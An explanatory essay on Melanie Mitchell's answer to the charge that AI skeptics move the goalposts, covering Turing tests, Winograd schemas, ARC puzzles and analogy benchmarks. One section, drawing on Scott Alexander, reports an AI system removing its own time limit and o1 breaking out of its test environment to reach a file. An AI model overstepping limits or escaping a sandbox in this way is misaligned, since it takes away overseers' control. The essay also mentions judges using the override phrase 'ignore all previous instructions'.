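# Melanie Mitchell's reply to the charge that AI skeptics move the goalposts

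## What is the goalpost-moving charge, and who makes it?

People who doubt that machines are intelligent (AI skeptics) are often accused of moving the goalposts. Their accusers say that skeptics name a feat only an intelligent machine could manage, then decide, once a machine manages it, that it never required intelligence. Since skeptics can repeat this forever, the accusers argue, no result could change their minds. In *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*, an essay for the journal *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) explained the same history differently. She argued that tests of machine intelligence lose their standing because people learn what the tests failed to measure when machines pass them. Mitchell does not mention the accusation, so treating the essay as a reply to it is an interpretation.

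### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing set the first of these goalposts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He opened with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a page, because answering it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in typescript. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator must work out which is which. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the simplified version now called the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and must say which is the human.

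Turing liked the game because it separates intellect from body. A machine loses no marks for lacking skin or a voice, and the questions can cover anything. His samples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess endgame and an addition sum, which the witness gets wrong. The essay *Turing's Brainchild* compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns "delicate and unreliable judgments into indisputable results". The dispute has mostly been about whether the test measures the right thing. Turing did see that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose the game for that reason, but he answered that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Success ought therefore to be enough to show that a machine thinks, though failure would show little.

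Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with storage for about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He never made this figure a pass mark. He also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". People who accuse AI skeptics of moving the goalposts are, in effect, complaining that skeptics have gone on contradicting such talk for too long.

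### Abilities that stop counting

Turing suggested why the goalposts might move. He collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where "one" is a machine and X could be having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, making someone fall in love with it, or doing something really new. He noted that explaining how a machine might do one of these things rarely impresses people, because they think a mechanical method must be "really rather base".

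Researchers later gave the name "AI effect" to this pattern, in which an ability stops counting as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called it an "odd paradox" in the 2004 edition of her book *Machines Who Think*, because other fields absorb AI's practical successes and AI researchers keep only the problems they have not yet solved. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they say it is just computation. The news story *Winning car needs no driver*, which quotes Brooks saying that AI is everywhere, reports that experts "grouse" about losing credit in this way. One of its examples is NASA software that sifted through millions of possible antenna designs before settling on one.

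People can stop calling a technology AI without being at fault. Speech recognition became ordinary engineering because it started to work and companies sold it, and someone who no longer calls it AI may never have said that only a mind could do it. The goalpost-moving charge is that someone said beforehand that a feat would show a machine was intelligent, then backed out after a machine achieved it.

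### Alexander's fallen milestones

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compiled one of the fullest lists of such retreats in September 2024, in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. His first example is conversation, as measured by the Turing test. Nobody had yet run a full Turing test on modern language models (programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it), and he predicted that nobody would care about the result because people would just decide that the test was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed one the following year, and the news barely registered, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Alexander's next example is chess. Some scientists in the 1970s suggested that beating humans at chess would show true intelligence, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by brute-force search in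 1997, and chess no longer seemed a good test.

The next example is the Winograd schema, a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In a well-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy. Replace "big" with "small" and "it" becomes the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the reader has to know something about trophies, suitcases and fitting one thing inside another. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2011 (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022). According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 examples reached 57.1 per cent in 2018, and a version of the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1 per cent a year later.

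Alexander remembers one of the GPT models solving the test easily, and eminent scientists being so alarmed that they blamed test questions leaked into its training data. In their published history, Kocijan and colleagues instead credit several systems that their makers had trained further on this kind of problem. Gary Marcus, one of the most prominent skeptics, co-wrote that paper, which has the word "defeat" in its title, so he was hardly refusing to admit that machines had passed. The disagreement is about what passing meant. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* attributes the result to weaknesses that a machine can exploit without human-level intelligence, which is the kind of explanation that people who complain about moving goalposts have come to expect.

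After that the proposed milestones multiplied, and in Alexander's view they fell "in the most ambiguous way possible". GPT-4 made excellent art and passable poetry, but only by blending what humans had made. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, found new proofs, but only of certain kinds and in one area of mathematics. AlphaFold, from the same company, solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold, but people called that mechanical. Users fell in love with chatbots, an item on Turing's 1950 list, but this supposedly proved only that the users were gullible. By 2024, he thought, people hardly dared to name a milestone any more, and a publishable scientific paper written by a machine would not convince anyone of anything.

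The list doesn't fully support the charge, because it names nobody who set a test and then disowned it. The only person it names as setting a test is Turing, who was not a skeptic. The chess enthusiasts of the 1970s and the people who were unimpressed by Deep Blue in 1997 may have been different people, in which case no individual moved the goalposts. The Winograd case fits the charge better, because Alexander attributes both the promise and the excuse to the same group of scientists, only a few years apart.

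Alexander is also less accusatory than his list suggests. He offers three explanations for the pattern. Perhaps intelligence has turned out to be unexpectedly easy to mimic, which seems right for ELIZA, the simple chatbot that fooled people in the 1960s. Perhaps human egos are so fragile that people will always refuse to call a machine intelligent. Or perhaps "intelligence" is an empty word, because the mechanism behind it always looks, on close inspection, like search, statistics or pattern matching, and only minds that nobody understands yet still seem magical. Alexander endorses all three. Any single advance feels to him like a mere trick, but dismissing the whole series feels like "culpable moving of goalposts". When he tries to consider the question soberly, he leans towards the idea that intelligence consists of unintelligent parts.

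The explanation from mimicry is close to Mitchell's own, so a leading statement of the charge already includes a good part of the defence. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the idea of unintelligent parts. Saying that ELIZA mimicked intelligence without having it assumes that ELIZA lacked something. But if intelligence consists entirely of unintelligent parts, "it's only search" may describe a machine accurately and still be no reason to deny that it is intelligent. Someone can hold both views by applying them to different machines, but they then need a way to decide which view applies to which machine, and the essay doesn't offer one.

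### Pride

"Moving the goalposts" can mean several different complaints, which need different evidence. One is that skeptics revise their tests because they want humans to stay special. Turing made an early version of this complaint in 1950, in his reply to what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection. He wrote that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals may feel this most strongly because they value thinking more than others do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued, in Scientific American's summary, that people demote each newly automated skill to a mechanical one to preserve human distinction. Mikhail Belkin, a data scientist at the University of California San Diego, told the university's Erika Johnson that the subject is emotionally charged because it "challenges human exceptionalism", and he grouped it with the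 ideas of Copernicus and Darwin.

Some experimental evidence supports this. The psychologists Santoro and Monin gave about 800 people an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then asked them to rate how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Stanford's business school reports that readers of the AI article gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. So ideas about what makes people human do shift in response to AI. But the participants were rating what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence, and they had not committed to any test beforehand. A skeptic motivated by wounded pride could still be right, and Turing thought the feeling called for consolation rather than refutation.

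### Skeptics whom nothing could refute

The complaint about method is that the skeptic's position is built so that no evidence could count against it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made this complaint against Marcus in 2022, in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that critics now want a machine to reason the way humans do, as well as match human performance. Neuroscience has no settled theory of how humans reason, so nobody could ever show that a machine meets this demand, which Hoel calls "an impossible goalpost".

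Hoel's evidence is Marcus's record. In 2012 Marcus wrote that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, lacked ways of representing causal relationships and had no obvious way of performing logical inferences. By 2022, Hoel says, models could do both, and Marcus was still calling current AI "fundamentally" illiterate. This is damaging, but it doesn't quite prove Hoel's point, because a prediction that turned out false was one that evidence could refute. Marcus had also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's) arriving by 2029, with conditions such as working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Hoel asks what such a bet is worth when the goalposts keep moving, though a public bet on stated terms seems to fix them in place. The record does show that Marcus's particular predictions failed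 while his overall verdict did not change.

Belkin and three co-authors have since made a broader argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*. They hold that by reasonable standards current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and reject additional requirements they consider illegitimate. They argue that a machine need not be infallible or master every field, because no human meets those standards, and that it need not work like a brain. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that there is no "bright line" test and that, with machines as with people, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

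They sort that evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes. The lowest is what Turing's test demands: basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans ever make. In February 2026 the four judged that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers, and they pointed out that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. A skeptic can find a flaw in any one test but now has to explain away many results together. Chen and colleagues object to a double standard, a demand made of machines and never of people. This differs from the charge of moving the goalposts, because such a demand can be unfair even if it has never changed. They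 say industry leaders are at fault as well as skeptics, often asking for perfect reliability or instant learning because those things are profitable.

Some philosophers replied that a double standard is justified. In the comments at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin brought up an old thought experiment in which a big enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. How an answer was produced is therefore relevant evidence. He wrote that a shopper can trust a quick glance at the fruit in a grocery, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. When asked whether output alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no. He hasn't moved the goalposts, because he never accepted that behaviour could settle the question. The same is true of the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes as demanding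 in 1949 that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". People like Maudlin and Jefferson may be mistaken about intelligence, but showing that requires an argument about whether behaviour is enough, rather than another passed test.

### Warnings that nobody heeds

Skeptics can also be faulted for the consequences of their criticism, even if they are all honest and open to refutation. Hoel argues that critics who judge AI by its resemblance to people "delay everyone from taking these new technologies as seriously" as they should, while companies go on building stranger and more capable systems. Definitions of AGI can also have financial consequences. Scientific American reports that under an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

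Alexander has the same worry about signs that AI is dangerous. In 2010, he writes, it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to its users, do things its makers never intended, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test environment. By September 2024 AI systems had done all of these, and each case had a dull explanation. A paper-writing system from the Japanese startup Sakana removed the time limit its makers had set. But its coding tool worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, and the error here was that time had run out. OpenAI's o1 model was told to break into a protected file and found that the testers had accidentally made the file unreachable. It then got into a part of the computer meant to be off limits and set up a new test environment with the file inside. OpenAI called this benign but added that it showed elements of "power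 seeking".

He fears that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it." He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet, and everyone leaves the problem to the cybersecurity people. He can't say that any single dismissal is wrong, which makes it hard to draw a red line, meaning a sign of danger that people agree on in advance.

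The parallel with chess holds only in part. Deep Blue's method mattered because winning at chess was supposed to be evidence of general intelligence. Some of the danger signs were evidence in the same way. People expected a machine to remove its own limits only if it had acquired aims of its own, but the Sakana case shows that a machine can do so without them. Limits also restrict what a machine can do, though, and removing them ends that restriction even if an explanation of the method shows that the system had no harmful aim.

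## What does Mitchell's essay argue, and does the argument work?

Mitchell covers some of the same history as Alexander's list but blames the tests. She makes no claim about anyone's motives, so her essay can't clear a particular skeptic of bad faith. It does give an honest person a reason to stop trusting a test after a machine passes it. The machine may have passed without having the quality that people wanted to detect.

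Mitchell reads Turing's game as a philosophical thought experiment that the public later mistook for a practical test. Turing said almost nothing about who should judge or what they should know, and he mentioned five minutes of questioning as part of a prediction rather than a rule for the test. People who ran the test had to settle these details themselves, and the results have depended heavily on their choices.

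### Tests up to 2024

At a 2014 competition, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations. The organisers treated Turing's 70 per cent forecast as a pass mark and announced that a machine had passed. Mitchell attributes the result to short conversations, judges of uneven expertise and the ELIZA effect, the human tendency to credit understanding to anything that converses. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, recalls that AI researchers mostly seemed to agree, silently, that the event was unimportant. They had never accepted the organisers' pass mark, so they were not moving the goalposts, though it may look that way.

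Her next case is the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. She describes it as the harder test, with longer conversations, more expert judges and a requirement to fool at least half of them. No program ever did. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports criticisms that the judges were untrained and decided quickly, and that the contest rewarded gimmicks. If the critics are right about the judges, the programs failed an easier test than Mitchell describes, which makes their failure more significant.

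Language models did better. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked for five minutes with one partner, either a person or a machine. Judges identified GPT-4 as human in 54 per cent of rounds, ELIZA in 22 per cent and real humans in 67 per cent. This two-party test is easier for the machine than Turing's three-party one, because the judge can't compare it directly with a real person. Mitchell pointed out that nobody had yet tried such models with longer conversations and expert judges. In *Beyond Turing*, published in Communications of the ACM that year, she also said that people glibly say language models have passed the Turing test, "which in fact they haven't".

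### Longer conversations and expert judges

Language models have now passed a version of the Turing test. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in March 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 undergraduates and online workers play 1,023 five-minute games of the three-party test. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. They chose ELIZA only 23 per cent of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

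To do well, the models needed a prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent when the prompt said only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, with some background information. The lack of a persona may also help explain why Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got such a different result with the older GPT-4-Turbo. In their three-party test, which had no time limit, all but one of 37 judges identified the machine.

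Jones and Bergen then repeated their test with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent, and judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen set no time limit for the games in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with relatively little training text, but 17 of the 36 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though a typical judge asked only about five questions. These studies therefore meet Mitchell's demand for longer conversations, at least up to 15 minutes of continuous talk.

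Mitchell's demand for expert judges has not been met. Jones and Bergen used lay judges and left experts in AI or psychology to future work. Evidence conflicts on how much expertise would help. In an earlier two-party test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them. In the three-party games, however, neither such knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. Tactics did seem to matter. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried stock tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. In Finland, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right only twice.

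The transcripts also contain clues that the lay judges missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that AI systems, given 557 of the longer pairs of conversations from the five-minute games, correctly identified the human up to 78 per cent of the time. The live judges had been right in about 53 per cent of all games. The two figures cover different sets of games, and both mix strong and weak machines, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a skilled human judge might beat chance.

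However, a machine that expert judges can identify might still pass the test Turing had in mind. He wrote of an "average interrogator", and Pantsar cites a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that the judges should not be experts about machines. Mitchell's standard is stricter. Machines have passed by Turing's standard, so her essay has to rest on its other claim, that passing would not show general intelligence.

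### The lesson of chess

Mitchell supports that claim with the example of chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and so would be able to do more than play chess. Deep Blue later beat Garry Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. Mitchell concludes that people had been wrong about what chess requires.

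This supplies the names missing from Alexander's list, and they don't fit the goalpost-moving charge very well. Newell and Simon were enthusiasts for machine intelligence. Hofstadter did change his mind, but he did so openly. He told *The New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

Non-skeptics draw this lesson too. Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread alarm about advanced AI, does so in his first chapter. He writes that one might have thought great chess required abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking, yet a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. But in the same chapter he says that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would probably have built general intelligence already, or be a short step from it. Someone can therefore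 accept everything Mitchell says about chess and still expect conversation to be different.

### The argument in steps

Mitchell's reasoning has the same form for chess and for conversation:

1. People believed that some ability guarantees general intelligence.
2. A machine has that ability.
3. That machine lacks general intelligence.
4. So the ability does not guarantee general intelligence.

The argument is valid, since one machine that has the ability but lacks general intelligence is enough to refute the claim that the ability guarantees general intelligence. The argument's validity doesn't depend on what people used to believe. Its soundness depends on whether the machine really lacks general intelligence. Nearly everyone agrees that this is true of Deep Blue, which couldn't have played draughts or answered a question about the weather. But many people, including Chen and colleagues,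 think current language models have general intelligence.

An opponent can therefore reverse the argument and still reason validly. If human-like conversation guarantees general intelligence, and GPT-4.5 converses like a human, then GPT-4.5 has general intelligence. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models do not think. Logic alone doesn't determine which claim to give up. A skeptic who gives up the first claim only because language models passed the test is assuming that the models don't think, which the opponent disputes.

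Chess avoids this problem because people could check Deep Blue's other abilities and see that it had none. Conversation has no equally clear case. ELIZA and Goostman are the obvious candidates, since few people think either was intelligent, but neither won half its games against real people. Goostman fooled a third of its judges, and ELIZA never did that well in the three-party games.

An experiment by Rahimov and colleagues supports this. They prompted Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, to act human. Only 18 of 41 judges recognised it as a machine after chatting with it alone for two minutes, but 22 of 31 other judges did when they had five minutes, a human to compare it with and a cash bonus for being right. The simple machines in this record have done well in loose versions of the test and badly in strict ones. Their results show that a loose test is worthless, but not that the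 strict test is. The only machines known to have passed the strict version are large language models, whose intelligence is what's in dispute.

Mitchell is careful to claim only that fluent conversation is not conclusive proof of general intelligence, and that people may still learn its limits from ChatGPT and its successors. She also has some support for this that doesn't depend on judging whether any machine is intelligent.

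### Fluency and thought

This support comes from the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko of MIT. Brain scans by Fedorenko and her colleagues show that language regions respond very little when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems, which depend largely on other networks. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language to brain damage, can often still calculate and play chess. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Mahowald, Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which draws on reasoning and knowledge. They call it a fallacy to infer that whatever is good at language is also good at thinking.

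Evidence from aphasia shows that thought can survive without language, but Mitchell needs to show the reverse, that language can exist without much thought. Having separate brain networks for language and thought makes that possible in principle. But healthy people use both networks in conversation, and a judge in Turing's game can test reasoning through language, as Turing's own sample questions about chess and addition do. How far Fedorenko's findings discredit the test therefore depends on what judges ask.

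In the five-minute games of Jones and Bergen, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The persona prompt supports this reading, since it doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model's intelligence.

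There are two replies. The first, from Jones and Bergen, is that superficial habits can give a machine away but can't explain a win, because a winning machine has to seem more human than the person beside it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks slang and typos are enough, though seeming human in small talk may still require little reasoning. The second is that the prompt merely told the model what the judges were looking for. Bergen took the need for coaching as a sign that models can act human without being able to work out how. The Finnish experiment has since weakened that point. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own role prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

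### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block had argued decades earlier that the ability to converse does not guarantee intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a test of fixed length, such as an hour, and a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into it and store them all in a machine. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as the programmers, but all the intelligence would be theirs. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

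We can accept Block's argument without settling whether ChatGPT thinks, because the design of his hypothetical machine shows that it only looks things up. Block published the argument long before any machine came close to passing the Turing test, so skeptics can't have invented it afterwards as an excuse.

The weakness of Block's example is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge chose between only ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns. The machine would need a stored reply for each of 10<sup>100</sup> sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The example still refutes the claim that passing *must* involve intelligence, but it leaves open whether any machine small enough to exist could pass without intelligence. Language models are too small to be working from a table of this kind. Segersven and Henttonen say that objections like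 Block's understate how much competence fluent interaction requires, although they don't think the test settles whether a machine has general intelligence either.

Maudlin, who used the same look-up table against Chen and colleagues, thinks its size is irrelevant. In his comments at Daily Nous, he adds that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the visible universe, and he cites language models as proof. That would fill the gap in Block's argument, but only for readers who already think language models are unintelligent.

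### Judging other people

The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* argues that passing the test could still be good evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it. Chen and colleagues need only this weaker claim, because their case rests on many results together. They can accept Mitchell's conclusion about conversation and still count conversation as part of the evidence. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, they argue that people never "peer inside" one another's heads to check for understanding, but infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. They argue that fairness requires judging machines the same way.

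Maudlin answers that people never judge by behaviour alone. In the Daily Nous comments, he says that each of us starts from our own case and credits others with intelligence when we have good reason to think they are doing something similar to what we do. Knowing that a speaker has a normal human brain is part of that reason. He regards the step from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which must take into account everything known about the speaker, including where it came from. He would more readily infer intelligence in a silicon-based alien, which had presumably evolved, than in a computer that a large team of engineers had built.

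Maudlin is right that origins count as evidence. Imitation is a serious rival explanation for human-sounding talk when it comes from a system trained on enormous amounts of human writing, but not when it comes from an ordinary stranger. But he also admits that nobody understands how humans produce intelligent behaviour, which makes it hard to say whether a machine does it in a similar enough way. Imitation also explains a convincing chat about somebody's weekend much more easily than a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before.

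## Has Mitchell changed her own tests as AI has improved?

By July 2023, a year before her essay on the Turing test, Mitchell was already saying that a machine can pass a test for the wrong reasons. The date matters because anyone can say this after the fact. OpenAI had recently reported high scores for GPT-4 on the bar exam and other exams meant for people, and in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) Mitchell gave three reasons for caution. First, the model might have seen the questions in training. Second, it might fail if the wording changed. A business school professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question, but when Mitchell posed another question on the same concept, the answer was incoherent. Third, it might be using a shortcut, a statistical pattern that produces right answers without any grasp of the subject. One system that recognised malignant skin tumours in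 photographs relied partly on the presence of rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant tumours.

The column came after GPT-4's exam results, so the timing supports her critics on exams. But her objection is older. In April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Mitchell discussed a DeepMind system in Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*. The system played the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, much better than any human. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, it couldn't adapt. Mitchell concluded that it had learned patterns of pixels and not the idea of a paddle or a ball. So she was already asking whether a system could still do a task after small changes that wouldn't trouble a person, though this system, too, had already outperformed people.

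### Right grids and wrong rules

The dates are clearest for Mitchell's work on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In May 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a simpler set in which each puzzle is about one basic idea, such as inside and outside. People did much better than machines on it. Even so, the three researchers were already complaining that when AI systems succeeded at abstraction puzzles, hardly anyone checked whether they had grasped the concepts.

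In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about as well as people on ARC. Within days, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), Mitchell called the result "quite amazing" and asked whether o3 had used the kind of abstraction that Chollet designed ARC to measure. She suggested finding out by varying the puzzles, testing the same concepts in other settings, and looking at how well such systems explain their own reasoning.

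Mitchell and her colleagues then did the last of these in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They gave the 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models received the puzzles either as images or as text in which a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. For comparison, the team used answers from people who had worked from images in the 2023 study. Team members then sorted the rules by hand into those that were intended, those that were unintended but still fitted the examples, and those that were wrong.

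In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. o3 produced that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. If the row is coded 3, 5, 7, each number appears once, and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. If the row is 5, 7, 3, the middle colour is 7, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The rule happened to fit all the examples and produce the correct grid, so an ordinary score would have counted it as a success. A person looking at the colours would probably not have thought of it, because colours have no numerical order.

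The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which each model, with access to programming tools, produced the correct grid, and the percentage on which it stated the intended rule. The intended-rule figures for text combine the team's separate results for correct and incorrect grids.

| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
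| o3 | 76 | 57 | 29 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 57 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 46 | 6 | 24 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73 | at least 54 |

With text, o3 slightly outscored people, but 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's, so its score overstated what it had grasped. With images, the scores understated what the models had grasped. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid, and all three models often went wrong because they misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong. Someone who only wanted an excuse to dismiss machines would have had little reason to publish evidence that the models were more able than their scores indicated.

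The comparison with people is less certain than the 7 per cent figure makes it seem. The team couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and the 2023 study collected no rules for incorrect ones, which is why the table uses "at least". Nobody gave people the number-coded version either, and they might have found the same shortcuts in it. Still, the models seem to depend on the numbers. When Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as ? and &, leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged, GPT-5.2's average score on ARC fell from 79 to 65 per cent.

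On ARC the dates mostly support Mitchell, because she and her colleagues were already asking for more than accuracy while machines were still failing. Her critics are right, though, that in 2023 the team treated low scores as evidence that machines lacked the ability, without first ruling out a bad prompt or an unfair format, yet thought high scores needed further investigation. Her group noticed the problem itself within months. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) conceded that the earlier instructions to GPT-4 had been too simple, and that it might be unfair to compare people who saw pictures with a model that saw only text. They reran the test with fuller instructions and a solved example, and gave some of the puzzles as images to GPT-4V, which could read them.

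### Five more skills

By September 2026 the leading models could solve most of the original ARC puzzles, and *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) added five tasks to each puzzle. A model had to write a program that carries out the puzzle's rule, judge whether new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Five models produced the right grid on 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles but passed all five new tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 newly made puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent.

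The timing here gives the critics a stronger case. Mitchell's group began to require all five skills only after accuracy on ARC had nearly reached its ceiling. The group also hasn't formally studied how people do on the test. People scored 73 per cent on a single task with the easier ConceptARC puzzles, so they might also do badly on a test that requires five successes out of five. Until people are tested, the low scores can't show that machines do worse than people, and holding only machines to this standard would be the kind of double standard that Chen and colleagues object to. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning settings.

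Mitchell's group adapted four of the five new tasks from a 2025 study by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, rather than inventing them to embarrass the models that had mastered ARC. That study tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Even without a human baseline, the results show that the extra tasks pick up differences that accuracy misses. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score of the five models, yet it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the five-part test.

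### Altered alphabets

Letter-string analogies fit the goalpost-moving charge more closely, because they were Mitchell's own test. As a doctoral student of Douglas Hofstadter, she worked on Copycat, a program that solved puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The natural answer is pqrt. In the 2021 interview she said that people are very good at analogies and that nobody had yet worked out how to make computers good at them. Two years later Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 had beaten people on three sets of analogy problems, including letter strings, and come close on a fourth.

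Martha Lewis and Mitchell responded by giving the solver a new alphabet, either one with some letters out of order or one made of symbols. If w comes after s in the new alphabet, for instance, the answer to the puzzle above becomes pqrw. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved these versions about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. She and Lewis saw a similar pattern in most of their variations on the other problems, which used short stories and grids of digits.

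Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered alphabets also require counting positions in a list, which language models are bad at, and that GPT-4 could solve the problems when it could write and run code. If they are right, Lewis and Mitchell mistook a weakness at counting for a weakness at analogy, much as a model can find the correct rule for ConceptARC images and still score low. People didn't need code, which shows only that they count better.

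Lewis and Mitchell did write a new test after a machine had passed the old one, but the standard behind it wasn't new. Reordering the alphabet is the same kind of check as moving the paddle in Breakout, which Mitchell had described two years before the GPT-3 result. Her 2023 column isn't enough to show this, because it dates from the same year as that result.

### Babies and kiwis

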